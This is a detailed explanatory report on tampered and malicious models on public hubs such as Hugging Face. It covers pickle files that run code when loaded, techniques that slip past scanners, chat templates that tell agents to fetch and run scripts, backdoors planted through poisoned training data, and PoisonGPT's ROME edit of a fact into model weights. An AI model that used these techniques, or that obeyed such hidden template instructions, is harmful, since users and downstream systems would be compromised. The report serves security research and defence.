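# Malicious and tampered models on public model hubs: the documented cases

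## How public model hubs work and how a shared model can be tampered with

A public model hub is a website where anyone can publish an AI model for others to download and run. People mainly share the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, so users can run the model on their own machines instead of sending questions to a company's servers. The company Hugging Face owns the biggest hub. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, call it the primary global platform for sharing such models since 2019. ModelScope, OpenCSG and PyTorch Hub are smaller hubs, and Ollama, a program for running models at home, has its own library.

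On 26 November 2026, Hugging Face held 3,273,389 public model repositories, each containing one published model and everything that belongs to it. The count comes from a security researcher's scan of the whole site, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026). According to the analyst firm theCUBE Research, the total grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August of that year, or about 2,500 new repositories a day. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) consider manual review impractical at this scale and automated scanning insufficient.

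According to theCUBE Research, about 85.6% of models on the hub have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories (roughly 44,000) account for 99.2% of all downloads. A malicious file is easy to upload but much harder to get in front of people. An attacker who publishes under a new name starts with no audience and has to rely on the popularity of something people already use.

Each repository has a two-part address, such as Qwen/Qwen3-4B-GGUF. The part before the slash is the namespace, the name of the account that publishes the model, and the part after it is the model's name. The repository contains the weights, often split over several files; a settings file that describes the network's structure; the files that cut text into units the model can process; sometimes Python code; and a description page. The publisher need not be the model's maker, so a famous model name after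 the slash does not identify who prepared the files. Longpre and colleagues document a growing layer of third parties who compress and repackage other people's models. Users depend on them because the original is often too big for a home computer.

### From a name to a running model

A developer usually fetches a model with a single line of code that contains the model's address. The line calls a loading library, most often Transformers, which Hugging Face maintains. The library requests the files at that address, and the hub sends the version the account's owner uploaded most recently. A developer can instead request one exact version, which is called pinning. The hub's command-line tool accepts a "revision" along with the repository's name, according to Open Skill Index's *hf-cli*. Pinning protects against a later replacement, but not against a version that was already bad when the developer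 chose it.

The library then saves the files in a local folder, called the cache, so that it doesn't have to download them again next time. It may still contact the hub to check whether the files have changed. For example, LlamaCppEx, a small library for running models from the Elixir programming language, stores a fingerprint from the server next to each cached file. If the fingerprint on the hub differs, the model there has changed.

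The library then loads the model by reading the settings file, building an empty network of the right shape and filling it with the weights. If the library does not know the network's design, it needs extra Python code from the repository and runs that too. No step in this sequence verifies who controls the namespace, and the library identifies the model only by its address. Everything before the user's first question can happen on a server with no person watching.

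### File formats, templates and loading code

Pickle is Python's old format for saving objects, and for years researchers saved their models in it. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include a call to any program, so just opening the file can run an attacker's code. Siddiq and colleagues cite earlier discoveries of pickle models that stole credentials or gave an attacker remote control of the machine.

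Safetensors is the replacement that Hugging Face promotes. It stores only blocks of numbers (tensors) and a table of their layout, so loading it runs no code. Düzgün explains that the loader also rejects any file whose declared tensors do not fill it exactly, which leaves no spare room. Safetensors cannot detect whether the numbers themselves have been tampered with, so tampered weights load normally.

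GGUF packs a whole model into one file for use on a personal computer. The file starts with a header and a table of descriptive data, followed by a table of the tensors, some padding, and the weights. Programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio read only the byte ranges that the header points to, so extra bytes after the last tensor do not affect the model's loading or output and trigger no warning.

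A chat template is a small script that runs before every reply and turns the conversation into the exact text the model reads, with markers showing who is speaking. A GGUF file stores the template in its metadata, while other formats keep it in a separate file. Düzgün notes that the usual GGUF programs run the script in a restricted engine without Python, so it cannot reach the operating system by itself. But it can add sentences that the model reads and the user never sees.

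When a research group builds a network with a new component, it has to ship custom loading code, the Python that describes the component, or every user would have to write it again. Transformers runs such code only if the user turns on a setting named trust_remote_code, and the code can then do anything that other programs started by the user can do. Siddiq and colleagues use DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open models, as their example of a model loaded this way. They examined around 45,000 repositories with custom code across five hubs, which is a small share of the total, since Hugging Face alone held more than two million models when they wrote. But if well-known models are among them, users get into the habit of turning the setting on.

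### What a download count measures

Nearly every account of a malicious model gives a number of downloads, which is easy to mistake for the number of users. Hugging Face counts downloads on its own servers. According to its *Models Download Stats*, each repository has certain "query files", by default the settings file, and every request for one of them counts as a download. This includes requests for only the file's header, for example to check whether the file has changed. A company server that restarts every hour and checks the hub each time can therefore add 24 downloads a day, even if the model has no new users.

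Hugging Face has a separate rule for GGUF repositories, where it counts each GGUF file as a download. These repositories often offer the same model at several levels of compression, so a person who copies a whole repository registers several downloads. Repeated requests for a model from one user also add up, because Hugging Face counts every request for a query file. It doesn't merge them as it does for datasets, where all requests from one internet address within five minutes count once, according to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*.

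Download counts can greatly overstate how many people use a model. In July 2026 Friedman recorded 255.4 million downloads for a single small model that converts sentences into numbers for search (*Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*). Hugging Face (2026) put its users at 13 million that spring. The model's downloads come to almost twenty per user, so automated systems very likely account for most of them.

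The download counter can also undercount. It does not register a program that fetches only the weights and never requests a query file, according to a reply in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*. It also misses copies that colleagues share with each other or that someone uploads again elsewhere. The figures can be revised later, and in *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?*, yjernite lists caches, changing internet addresses and the removal of spam downloads among the sources of noise. A publisher who wants a model to look popular can use a script to request it repeatedly.

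A download leads to an infection only if somebody loads the file, or follows the instructions that come with it, and the payload (the part that does the harm) works on that particular machine. A Windows program, for example, does nothing on a Linux server. Some downloads will also come from security firms' scanners and from researchers collecting samples. The title of Düzgün's article counts downloads as victims ("2400+ Victims"), but its text gives 2,428 downloads and adds that the number of affected users is equal or lower. That limit covers only the downloads the counter recorded, and the hidden program could have run on any number of computers, including none.

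### Four places where tampering can sit

The most familiar place to tamper with a shared model is the model file. An attacker can put harmful instructions into a pickle file, append a program to a GGUF file, or rewrite a GGUF file's chat template. Some of these changes leave traces that a scanner, software that checks uploads for known signs of malice, can look for without running anything. Researchers have also hidden programs in the least significant digits of the weights, an idea Düzgün traces to a 2021 experiment, EvilModel. This is a form of file tampering rather than a change to the model's behaviour, because the weights are used to store the program and something else must extract it.

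An attacker can also tamper with the code shipped alongside a model. Siddiq and colleagues describe a "malicious fork", in which the attacker copies a harmless model, adds a payload to its loading code, and publishes the result from their own account as an improved or compatible version. The weights are unchanged and the model works, so the victim has little reason to suspect it. A chat template in a separate file can carry hidden text in the same way.

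An attacker can also tamper with the weights themselves, by training the model further or editing the numbers directly. Either method can make the model state a falsehood or give it a behavioural backdoor, which makes it misbehave on chosen inputs and act normally otherwise. This tampering adds no malicious code for a scanner to find, and the file is valid in every format, including safetensors. A person who opens it sees billions of numbers with no readable meaning.

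An attacker can also take control of the name or account through which users fetch a model. An attacker who steals a publisher's password, or takes over a namespace that its owner has given up, can replace the files behind an address that people already use. Siddiq and colleagues add that files can be intercepted on the way, for instance through a compromised mirror or a poisoned cache. The attacker still has to deliver something harmful by one of the other means, but control of the name provides access to the publisher's existing users. Siddiq and colleagues argue that users are more inclined to switch on trust_remote_code for a source with a good reputation.

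Who gets hurt depends largely on where the tampering is. A payload in a pickle file or in loading code attacks the computer that loads the model. It steals passwords or gives the attacker access, and it may finish before the model answers its first question. The same kind of payload could be hidden in a game or spreadsheet, and ordinary security tools have some chance of catching it. Changed weights do harm through the model's answers or decisions rather than by attacking the computer. That harm can reach people who never downloaded the model but use a product built on it.

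Tampering that changes a model's output can also harm a computer. Düzgün found chat templates that told an agent (a model that can use tools and run commands without a person approving each step) to fetch and run a script, and others that made the model offer the user a command to paste.

Some publishers remove a model's safety training and openly advertise it, which is a separate problem. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face carried labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated" in July 2026. These models may help their users attack others, but the people who download them know what they are getting, so they are not tampered models in the sense used here.

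### What a stress scenario assumes

Security agencies and financial authorities have begun to rehearse AI crises. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held a four-hour exercise in Virginia in June 2024 and later held a second one. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) covered the first. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the purpose was to work out how companies and government share information during an incident centred on an AI-enabled system.

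Several of the other official scenarios involve attackers who use AI, rather than a model that somebody has tampered with. In the three scenarios in ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), a report by the European Union's watchdog for systemic risk, thieves, spies and saboteurs each get hold of a powerful model. Attackers also use AI in the two cyber scenarios from a British group of authorities and banks that Breeden (2026) mentions on behalf of the Bank of England in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. In the exercises behind RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, criminals exploit a fictional government-backed model.

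A French exercise held on 11 February 2025, alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris, centered on tampered models. *AI & Cyber* (2025), by France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, outlines the exercise, and ANSSI's *Situation Information file & guiding questions* gives the day-by-day script. A fictional supplier, NeuralForge, offers a widely used open-source office assistant and also builds proprietary models for special tasks. On day 1 a researcher reports a flaw in the assistant. By day 4 attackers have blackmailed a trading company and published some of its data, and the press is reporting victims in several countries. An airport considers itself safe because it uses only NeuralForge's proprietary video surveillance. On day 6 that system raises repeated false alarms and then orders an evacuation, which it is authorized to do, after people in the airport hold up a strange symbol in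 front of the cameras.

The exercise reveals only at the end that somebody had poisoned the training data behind both products. A certain sequence of text, hidden in white letters in a phishing email, triggered the planted behaviour in the assistant, and the symbol triggered it in the surveillance model. NeuralForge had begun a thorough review on day 3 but found the cause only after the evacuation. The attacker in the airport strand, supposedly working for a state, had been inside the supplier's systems since before the exercise began. The case is a break-in at a developer and involves no hub or scanner, but the same poisoned weights could also reach users through a hub.

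Financial authorities give a reason to fear that one tampered model could harm many firms at once. According to a November 2024 report on AI by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates regulators for the G20 countries, training a large language model from scratch costs too much for most banks and insurers, so they adapt models that others have trained. A shock to firms that share models and data could then hit them "as if it were a single institution". The report also lists the manipulation of weights among the attacks to expect, but it does so in a separate passage on cyber risk and doesn't describe a tampered model harming many firms. It is hard to tell whether the fear is proportionate because, according to a later FSB report, authorities lack data and can barely monitor dependence on outside AI suppliers.

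Put together, the French script and the FSB's reasoning give six assumptions, the elements of a "widely used model turns out to be compromised" scenario:

1. The model is trusted and widely used, meaning that organisations rely on it in daily work. A high download count alone would not show this.
2. The tampering passes the checks, both those of the hub and whatever tests the users run before they adopt the model.
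3. It stays undetected for a long time while the model is in use.
4. It alters the model's behaviour, so that the harm comes through outputs or decisions and not just through malware on the machine.
5. It hits many institutions together, because they share the model.
6. The loss is serious, in money, in interrupted services or in people's safety.

A scenario needs all six conditions to hold in the same event, whereas a real case may well meet only one or two. Meeting some of the conditions also makes others harder to meet. More people examine a popular model, which ought to shorten the time that tampering survives, and a backdoor that triggers often enough to cause large losses is detected sooner than one that almost never triggers. The exercise avoids these conflicts by assuming a rare trigger and a well-placed attacker.

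To judge what a documented case shows, readers need to know whether it was an attack, a demonstration or a research upload. An attack is meant to harm real users, a demonstration is meant to prove a point in public, and a research upload is a test that a scanner may flag as malicious even though no victim was intended. Readers also need to know how long the model was available, how many times it was downloaded and, where known, how many machines it affected. Who found the model matters too. A discovery by the hub is evidence about the hub's checks, while many published discoveries come from firms that sell scanners and have a reason to make the find sound large. Finally, readers need to know what harm has been established. Often none has, but harm may still have occurred, because people whose passwords leak seldom learn which file caused the leak.

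## Pickle files that run code when loaded, 2024 to 2026

Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *PickleBall* that almost all malicious models on Hugging Face use the pickle format. Pickle came to model sharing largely through PyTorch, the library that most researchers use to build models. PyTorch made pickle its official format for saving models in 2018, according to *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025). By then, security researchers had been warning for years that opening a pickle from a stranger is dangerous.

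### How loading a pickle runs code

Python runs the instructions in a pickle in order, keeping the data it is working with in a pile called the stack. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* starts with the simplest case, a pickle that stores one sentence. The pickle's instructions amount to "this is version 4 of the format, put this sentence on the stack, stop". At the stop instruction, Python returns whatever is on top of the stack.

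A model is harder to save, because Python cannot always rebuild its parts from stored values alone. Python therefore lets programmers give any kind of object a method called `__reduce__`. When Python saves the object it runs this method, which returns a function and the arguments to call it with, and writes both into the pickle. Only the function's name goes into the file. In a harmless example from Kellas and colleagues, the object is a tensor, and `__reduce__` returns a function that reads weights from a file, together with that file's name. Loading the pickle then takes four steps:

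1. Python looks up the weight-reading function by its name on the user's computer and puts it on the stack.
2. It puts the file name on top.
3. An instruction called REDUCE takes both off the stack, calls the function with the file name, and puts the result, a finished tensor, back on.
4. The stop instruction ends the load, and the user's program receives the tensor.

In step 3, Python does not check whether the function has anything to do with a model. The pickle can name any function on the computer, including one that runs system commands. It cannot define new functions, but it can contain text, and Python has built-in functions that run text as a program. Hugging Face demonstrates this by adding such a call to a pickle that stores a sentence. When the file is loaded, Python prints a joke message and then returns the sentence intact. An attacker would replace the joke with a harmful program,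 which would run with all the permissions of the user who loaded the file. The user could still get a working model.

### JFrog's survey of 2024

JFrog, a software security company, scans new models on Hugging Face several times a day. In 2024 it reported in *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* that it had found about 100 malicious ones. A newsletter summary, *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, reports that 95% were PyTorch models and the rest used TensorFlow Keras. It also reports that about half could hijack objects on the user's device and about 20% opened a reverse shell, in which the victim's computer connects to the attacker's and carries out the commands it receives.

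JFrog's main example was baller423/goober2, a PyTorch model from a new account. Its payload opened a reverse shell to a fixed internet address and had separate versions for Windows and other systems. The model had been deleted by then, but JFrog soon found the same payload with other addresses in models from an account named star23. One of them, baller13, had a warning on its description page not to download it.

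The address in goober2 belonged to KREONET, a network that connects South Korean universities and research institutes. JFrog took this as a possible sign that researchers were behind the model, and the warning on baller13's page also suggests researchers. The evidence is weak, because the address shows where the connection went, and an outsider could have been using a machine on that network. The newsletter also attributes a KREONET origin to "many other flagged models", but JFrog links only goober2 to the network and traces baller13's address to a data centre.

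JFrog also tried to find out what the attacker would do with a victim. It set up a decoy computer with fake passwords and the kind of software a data scientist would have, and let it connect to the attacker's server. The server sent no commands, and the connection broke off after a day. This could mean that the attacker had abandoned a test or had recognised the decoy. Users had reported another star23 model, baller8, as dangerous, and Hugging Face blocked it. JFrog concluded that these users were victims, but the reports do not establish that the payload ran on anyone's machine, because a user can report a file after reading a scan result or looking inside it.

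In March 2024 JFrog told the news site Ars Technica that only about 10 of the roughly 100 models were "truly malicious". JFrog's article says that it had removed false alarms and counted only models with real, harmful payloads, but also that most of the "malicious" payloads came from researchers and people hunting for bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reported security flaws. One payload just opened the calculator on a Mac. JFrog's own team had uploaded another to show that it could get past Hugging Face's scan. The 100 are therefore models that run code a user would not expect, and the 10 are those whose code would have compromised the user. If a fifth of the 100 opened reverse shells, JFrog must have left some of those out of the 10 as well.

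### nullifAI and the damaged pickles

ReversingLabs, another security company, reported two more malicious models in February 2025. One was glockr1/ballr7, and the other had a name that was all zeros. Both contained a reverse shell to a fixed address, and Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged either. ReversingLabs named the technique nullifAI.

The scanner, Picklescan, is an open-source program that looks for dangerous functions in pickle files. PyTorch normally packs its pickles into a ZIP archive, but these two models used the 7z format instead. ReversingLabs thinks this is probably why Picklescan did not flag them. The format also made the models nearly useless for an attack, because PyTorch's standard loading function cannot open 7z archives. A victim would have had to unpack the archive and load the pickle separately.

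The pickles were also damaged, with the payload near the start and the damage shortly after it. Python runs each instruction as it reads it, without first checking the rest of the file, so the payload runs before Python reaches the damage and stops with an error. Picklescan checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions. ReversingLabs confirmed the difference by making two harmless pickles that differed by one byte. Both wrote a short text file to disk when loaded, but Picklescan warned only about the intact one. For the damaged one, it reported an error and missed the dangerous function.

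ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January 2025, and Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours. It also changed Picklescan to detect dangerous functions in damaged files. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* estimates from screenshots of the deleted pages that the models had gone unnoticed for more than eight months. It also notes that the name "ballr7" closely resembles those of the models JFrog had found a year earlier. No victims are known. Neither repository imitated a well-known model, and ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of a new method than an attempt to infect people.

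### Rapid7's files and the fake Qwen2 model

Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned*, last updated in July 2026, describes a more complete operation. A single Hugging Face account held several pickle files with the .pth extension, which is common for PyTorch models. Two of them were only 495 bytes long, too small to contain a usable model. They held a command that fetched a script from the attacker's server and ran it. The script checked the computer's processor type, downloaded a matching program and started it. Another file on the account fetched this program from Hugging Face itself, so the hub was hosting the malware as well as the pickle files.

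The program connected to a server running VShell, a remote-control tool that its developer made for security testers. Rapid7 notes that attackers have since adopted it, including a group with suspected links to the Chinese state. A relay service hid the server, so Rapid7 could not tell who ran it. This case looks the most like a real attack of the pickle cases here, because it had working malware and a control server. However, Hugging Face was already showing a warning about the files when Rapid7 looked at them. Rapid7 reports no downloads or victims and does not explain how the attacker planned to get people to load files with names like ws.pth.

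The newest case comes from a single report on a personal website, *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026). On 27 March 2026 someone uploaded the repository LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model. Its settings file described a 24-layer network from Qwen2, a family of open language models, which would need hundreds of megabytes of weights. The model file was 10.2 kilobytes and contained no weights, only a reverse shell to a rented Amazon server in Singapore. The report's author found it on 30 March and notified Amazon and Hugging Face, which took the repository down. By then the download counter had reached 108. Hugging Face's scanners had either found no issue or not yet finished.

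The technical part of this account is credible. The uploader had packed the pickle in an older archive format that PyTorch can still open. Liu and colleagues had tested the same format seven months earlier, and all four scanners they tried missed it. But the report's claim that every scanner on Hugging Face failed to flag the file is too strong, since some had not yet run.

The claim that this was an attack in disguise is weaker. The repository's name did not mention Qwen2, and the settings file may have been there only because the Transformers library needs one to load a model. The account's name contained "Testing", and its owner changed the files 12 times over two days, which suggests experimentation. Each trial load could have added to the download count. The report does not show that the server in Singapore ever answered or that anyone's computer connected to it. For now, the case is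 best treated as a working payload of unknown purpose that was online for three days.

### What scanners match and why the lists leak

Hugging Face scans every file that users upload. Its checks include ClamAV, an ordinary antivirus program that does not cover pickle exploits, and a pickle scan that Hugging Face first built for itself and then merged into the open-source Picklescan project. The pickle scan reads a file's instructions without running them, extracts the names of all the functions the file would import, and compares them with lists of dangerous and safe functions. If a name is on neither list, Hugging Face displays it and lets the user judge. The company warns that the scan is "not 100% foolproof" and that it maintains the lists only as well as it can. It has since added outside scanners, including one from JFrog.

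A list of forbidden functions is bound to have gaps. Python programmers constantly write functions that call other functions, so dozens of innocently named functions in unrelated libraries may call a dangerous one. The security firm Trail of Bits points out in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) that a complete list would have to cover practically every Python library. As a test, the firm uploaded its own malicious pickle to Hugging Face, and the scanners did not flag it.

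Liu and colleagues measured how much four scanners miss. They searched Python's built-in libraries and three popular add-ons and found 133 functions that an attacker could misuse. The best scanner missed 89% of these, and the others missed nearly all. They also found 22 ways that common AI libraries can end up opening a pickle, for example from inside a compressed archive. All four scanners missed 19 of the 22. The scanner developers have since closed some of these gaps, partly because Liu and colleagues reported them, for which they received $6,000 in bounties.

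These rates show what a skilled attacker could get past the scanners. To test how scanners perform against malicious models that people have actually uploaded, Kellas and colleagues collected 84 malicious pickles, nearly all from Hugging Face, and 252 harmless ones. They compared two scanners with two restricted loaders, which open the file but allow only functions on an approved list.

| Tool | How it works | Malicious models missed (of 84) | Harmless models flagged or refused (of 252) |
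|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Compares imported functions with a forbidden list | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | Loads the model and watches for forbidden system calls | 40 (47.6%) | 0 (0%) |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Allows only a short, fixed list of functions | 0 (0%) | 95 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | Allows only functions that the model's own library needs | 0 (0%) | 51 (20.2%) |

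ModelTracer did badly because it ignores payloads that only read or write files. The results for all four tools are probably too favorable, because earlier scanners had already found 82 of the 84 malicious models, and those 82 cannot include any model that every scanner missed.

In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) tested newly designed attacks. They hid payloads in 1,000 harmless models in three ways and scanned the resulting 3,000 files with five open-source tools. About half of the scans detected nothing. Picklescan and ModelScan missed all 3,000 files.

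### False alarms

Scanners also flag many harmless files. For *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) collected pickle files from popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Hugging Face had scan results for 8,859 of them. It labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were image-recognition models built with Ultralytics, a popular library that uses a general-purpose Python function attackers also favour.

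They inspected another 685 pickles for which Hugging Face had no valid result, and those were harmless too. Picklescan flagged about a quarter of the harmless files that it managed to scan, so an "unsafe" label on a popular new model is weak evidence of an attack. Liu and colleagues worry about a "cry wolf" effect, in which users see so many needless warnings that they stop reading them. The popular repositories could still have contained malicious files, because nobody checked the thousands of "safe" and "caution" files in the same way.

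A scanner can instead work from a list of permitted functions and flag everything else. Trail of Bits built such a list for its scanner, Fickling, by checking which functions were imported by 3,000 pickles from the most popular repositories and approving the harmless ones. In Trail of Bits' own test, Fickling caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the clean ones. When Qin and colleagues tested Fickling, it flagged 99.6% of the harmless files. They blame its default list, which permits only a few of Python's basic building blocks. The two tests probably used different lists, and Trail of Bits took its clean files from the same hub on which it had based its list.

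DITTO, a scanner built by Qin and colleagues, checks what a pickle does with a function as well as the function's name. It traces the pickle's instructions without running the risky ones, then passes the relevant part of the trace to a language model, which classifies the pickle as either rebuilding a model or doing something else. On the researchers' own collection of 1,051 files, DITTO detected all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the rest. Nobody has yet reported how well it works against attackers who know its design. While preparing the collection, the researchers also found that one file labeled malicious in the PickleBall set was harmless.

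### What restricted loading changes

Users can ignore a scanner's warning, but a restricted loader stops the load with an error if the pickle references a function that is not on an approved list. PyTorch introduced such a loader, called the weights-only unpickler, as an option in 2022 and made it the default in version 2.6. The reverse shells described above depend on functions that do not belong on such a list, so a user running PyTorch 2.6 or later with default settings would very likely have been safe from them, regardless of what the scanners reported.

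Many harmless models, however, need functions outside the list. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 of the most popular repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them, or 15.4%, at least one model would not load under the restriction, and people downloaded these repositories 79.6 million times in one month. The developers of some AI libraries have responded by switching the protection off in their own code. Flair, a library for analysing text, does this for all its models. One of them has more than a million downloads, and Hugging Face's scanner marks it as suspicious, though Kellas and colleagues found it harmless when they checked. NeMo, a toolkit from the chip maker NVIDIA, also turns the protection off. When Liu and colleagues reported a related weakness in NeMo, NVIDIA agreed that the problem was real but said it could not fix it without making the program unusable.

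PickleBall is designed to keep the protection while blocking fewer harmless models. It analyses the source code of the library that made a model, works out which functions models from that library could need, and permits only those. In the test above, it loaded 79.8% of the harmless models, compared with 62.3% for PyTorch's loader, and both blocked every malicious model. Pradhan and colleagues later got past PyTorch's restriction with one of their three attacks, but only on computers where the victim had already installed software from the attacker.

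### What safetensors changes

Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022, avoids the problem because its files contain no instructions. According to *CryptoTensors* (2025), a file consists of a short prefix, a plain-text header and then the raw numbers. Trail of Bits has audited the format.

Most new models now seem to use safetensors or another format that contains no executable instructions. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Qin and colleagues used nearly the same popularity threshold but looked only at repositories created in the year to June 2026, and found pickle files in 9.3% of them (929 of 10,023). The two figures can't be read as a trend, because the first also includes older models that people still use. Some of the new pickle files are very popular, including one from OpenAI with 7.2 million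 downloads a month.

The older models matter because people keep downloading them. According to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), monthly downloads of repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. Most of the people downloading probably never opened a pickle file, since Kellas and colleagues attribute 1.7 billion of the monthly downloads to repositories that also offer the same model in safetensors format. Repositories with only pickle files accounted for more than 400 million.

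Pickle files also accompany some models whose weights are in a safe format. Meta published Llama 3.1 in safetensors but kept a pickle copy as a backup. Kellas and colleagues observed that people who adapt models such as Qwen-3 or DeepSeek-R1 sometimes also upload a pickle file that records their training settings. A user who checks only the format of the weights can overlook such a file. Safetensors also doesn't protect users from Python files that come with a model, which attackers turned to in the autumn of 2026.

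## PoisonGPT, a model edited to state a false fact

The malicious pickles all relied on a program that ran when somebody opened the file. In July 2023 the company Mithril Security published a tampered model that needed no such program. Mithril had changed some of the model's weights, which made it give a wrong answer to a history question.

*PoisonGPT* describes Huynh and Hardouin's work for the company. They edited GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. (Gagarin was the first man in space, and Neil Armstrong was the first on the moon.) The model seemed to answer other questions as before. Their imagined victim was a school that chooses GPT-J for a history chatbot.

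Mithril's researchers uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face from an account named EleuterAI, which is EleutherAI without the "h", and then announced what they had done. Hugging Face disabled the repository. Mithril says this was because it had publicly admitted that the model was malicious, and nothing suggests that Hugging Face's own checks had found it first. According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), Mithril had been in contact with Hugging Face beforehand but had not mentioned the upload.

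Exact dates for the lookalike repository are missing. A copy that Mithril Security lists under its own name was last updated on 2 July, and Tech Newsday's *Mithril Security employs AI model to spread misinformation* (2023) appeared on 12 July, so the lookalike was probably online for days or weeks rather than months.

PoisonGPT was a demonstration with no known victims. Mithril also used it to advertise AICert, its soon-to-launch tool for proving which data and code produced a model, and its article invited readers to join the waiting list.

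### How ROME changes one fact

Mithril used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). Meng and colleagues wanted to know where a language model stores its facts, and they developed ROME to test their answer.

A model like GPT-J processes text in a series of layers. For every word or piece of a word, each layer produces a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it to the next layer. Within a layer, a part called attention moves information between words, and another called the feed-forward network processes each word separately.

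To find the part that retrieves facts, Meng and colleagues ran an older model, GPT-2 XL, on 1,000 factual statements. They first ran it normally, then added random noise to the subject of each sentence, such as "Space Needle", which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored a single internal vector from the normal run. Restoring one vector in layer 15, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of the lost points, mostly through the feed-forward networks. They concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers retrieve stored information about a subject when the model processes the end of the subject's name.

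The lookup takes two steps. The first half of the feed-forward network turns the incoming vector into a key, k, which represents the subject. The second half multiplies the key by a matrix, W, and the result is a value, v = Wk, which holds what the model recalls. To edit a fact, ROME changes W so that one key produces a new value while all other keys produce nearly the same values as before. The formula needs these quantities:

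- W is the matrix before the edit, and W′ is the matrix after it.
- k∗ is the key of the subject whose fact is to change. ROME puts 50 short random texts in front of the subject, reads the key each time and takes the average.
- v∗ is the new value. ROME searches for a vector that makes the model predict the false answer when it replaces the network's output at the end of the subject. A penalty keeps the model's completions of "[subject] is a" close to the originals.
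- K is a matrix whose columns are the keys already in use, and V holds the values that belong to them.
- C is K times its own transpose, KKᵀ. It records which directions the existing keys mostly point in. Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text.
- L is a vector that gives the direction and size of the correction.

The derivation assumes that the old matrix is already the best fit to the stored facts, meaning that W makes the total squared error ‖WK − V‖² as small as possible. Calculus then gives WC = VKᵀ. The new matrix should minimise the same error, but under the condition that W′k∗ = v∗. The standard technique for such a condition (Lagrange multipliers) adds one term to the equation: W′C = VKᵀ + Lk∗ᵀ. Subtracting the old equation from the new one leaves (W′ − W)C = Lk∗ᵀ, and multiplying by the inverse of C gives the edit:

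W′ = W + L(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ

Putting this into the condition W′k∗ = v∗ and solving for L gives:

L = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

The numerator is the difference between the value the editor wants and the one the old matrix produces. The denominator is a number that scales the correction so that the new matrix maps the target key exactly to v∗. The added term is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, which makes it a rank-one matrix and gives the method its name.

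### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose that keys and values have two components, and that W and C are both the identity matrix, which returns every vector unchanged. The subject's key is k∗ = (1, 0), and the edit should make W map it to v∗ = (0, 1). Then C⁻¹k∗ is (1, 0), the denominator is 1, and L is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). Multiplying the column L by the row (1, 0) gives a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Adding this to W gives W′, with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

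| Key | Value before the edit | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited subject | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), a subject with no overlap | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), a subject with some overlap | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The edit gives the target key exactly the intended value and leaves the perpendicular key's value unchanged, but it also makes an unintended change to the third key's value. For any key k, the value shifts by L times (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk, which measures how much k overlaps with the edited subject's key. The third key's overlap is 0.6, so its value shifts by 0.6 × (−1, 1).

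The matrix C is meant to limit this damage. Suppose C has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) instead, so that keys with a large first component tend to have a large second one. The formula then gives a W′ with rows (0, 0.5) and (1, 0.5). The key (0.6, 0.8) now produces (0.4, 1), much closer to its old value, but the key (0, 1), which the first edit left unchanged, produces (0.5, 0.5). The correction reduces the damage to the kinds of key that are common in ordinary text and increases it for rare ones.

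Real keys have thousands of components, and two unrelated keys usually overlap very little, so the spill-over should be worst for subjects that resemble the edited one. The subject in Mithril's edit was the phrase "first man who landed on the moon", so ROME read the key at its last word, "moon". Other phrases about people landing on the moon probably produce similar keys, which puts facts about those people most at risk.

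### Was the edit surgical?

Huynh and Hardouin called the edit surgical and wrote that it left the model's other factual associations unaffected. As evidence, they ran the original and edited models on one benchmark, ToxiGen, and found that accuracy differed by only 0.1%. They concluded that if the original model had passed a safety threshold, the poisoned one would have passed it too.

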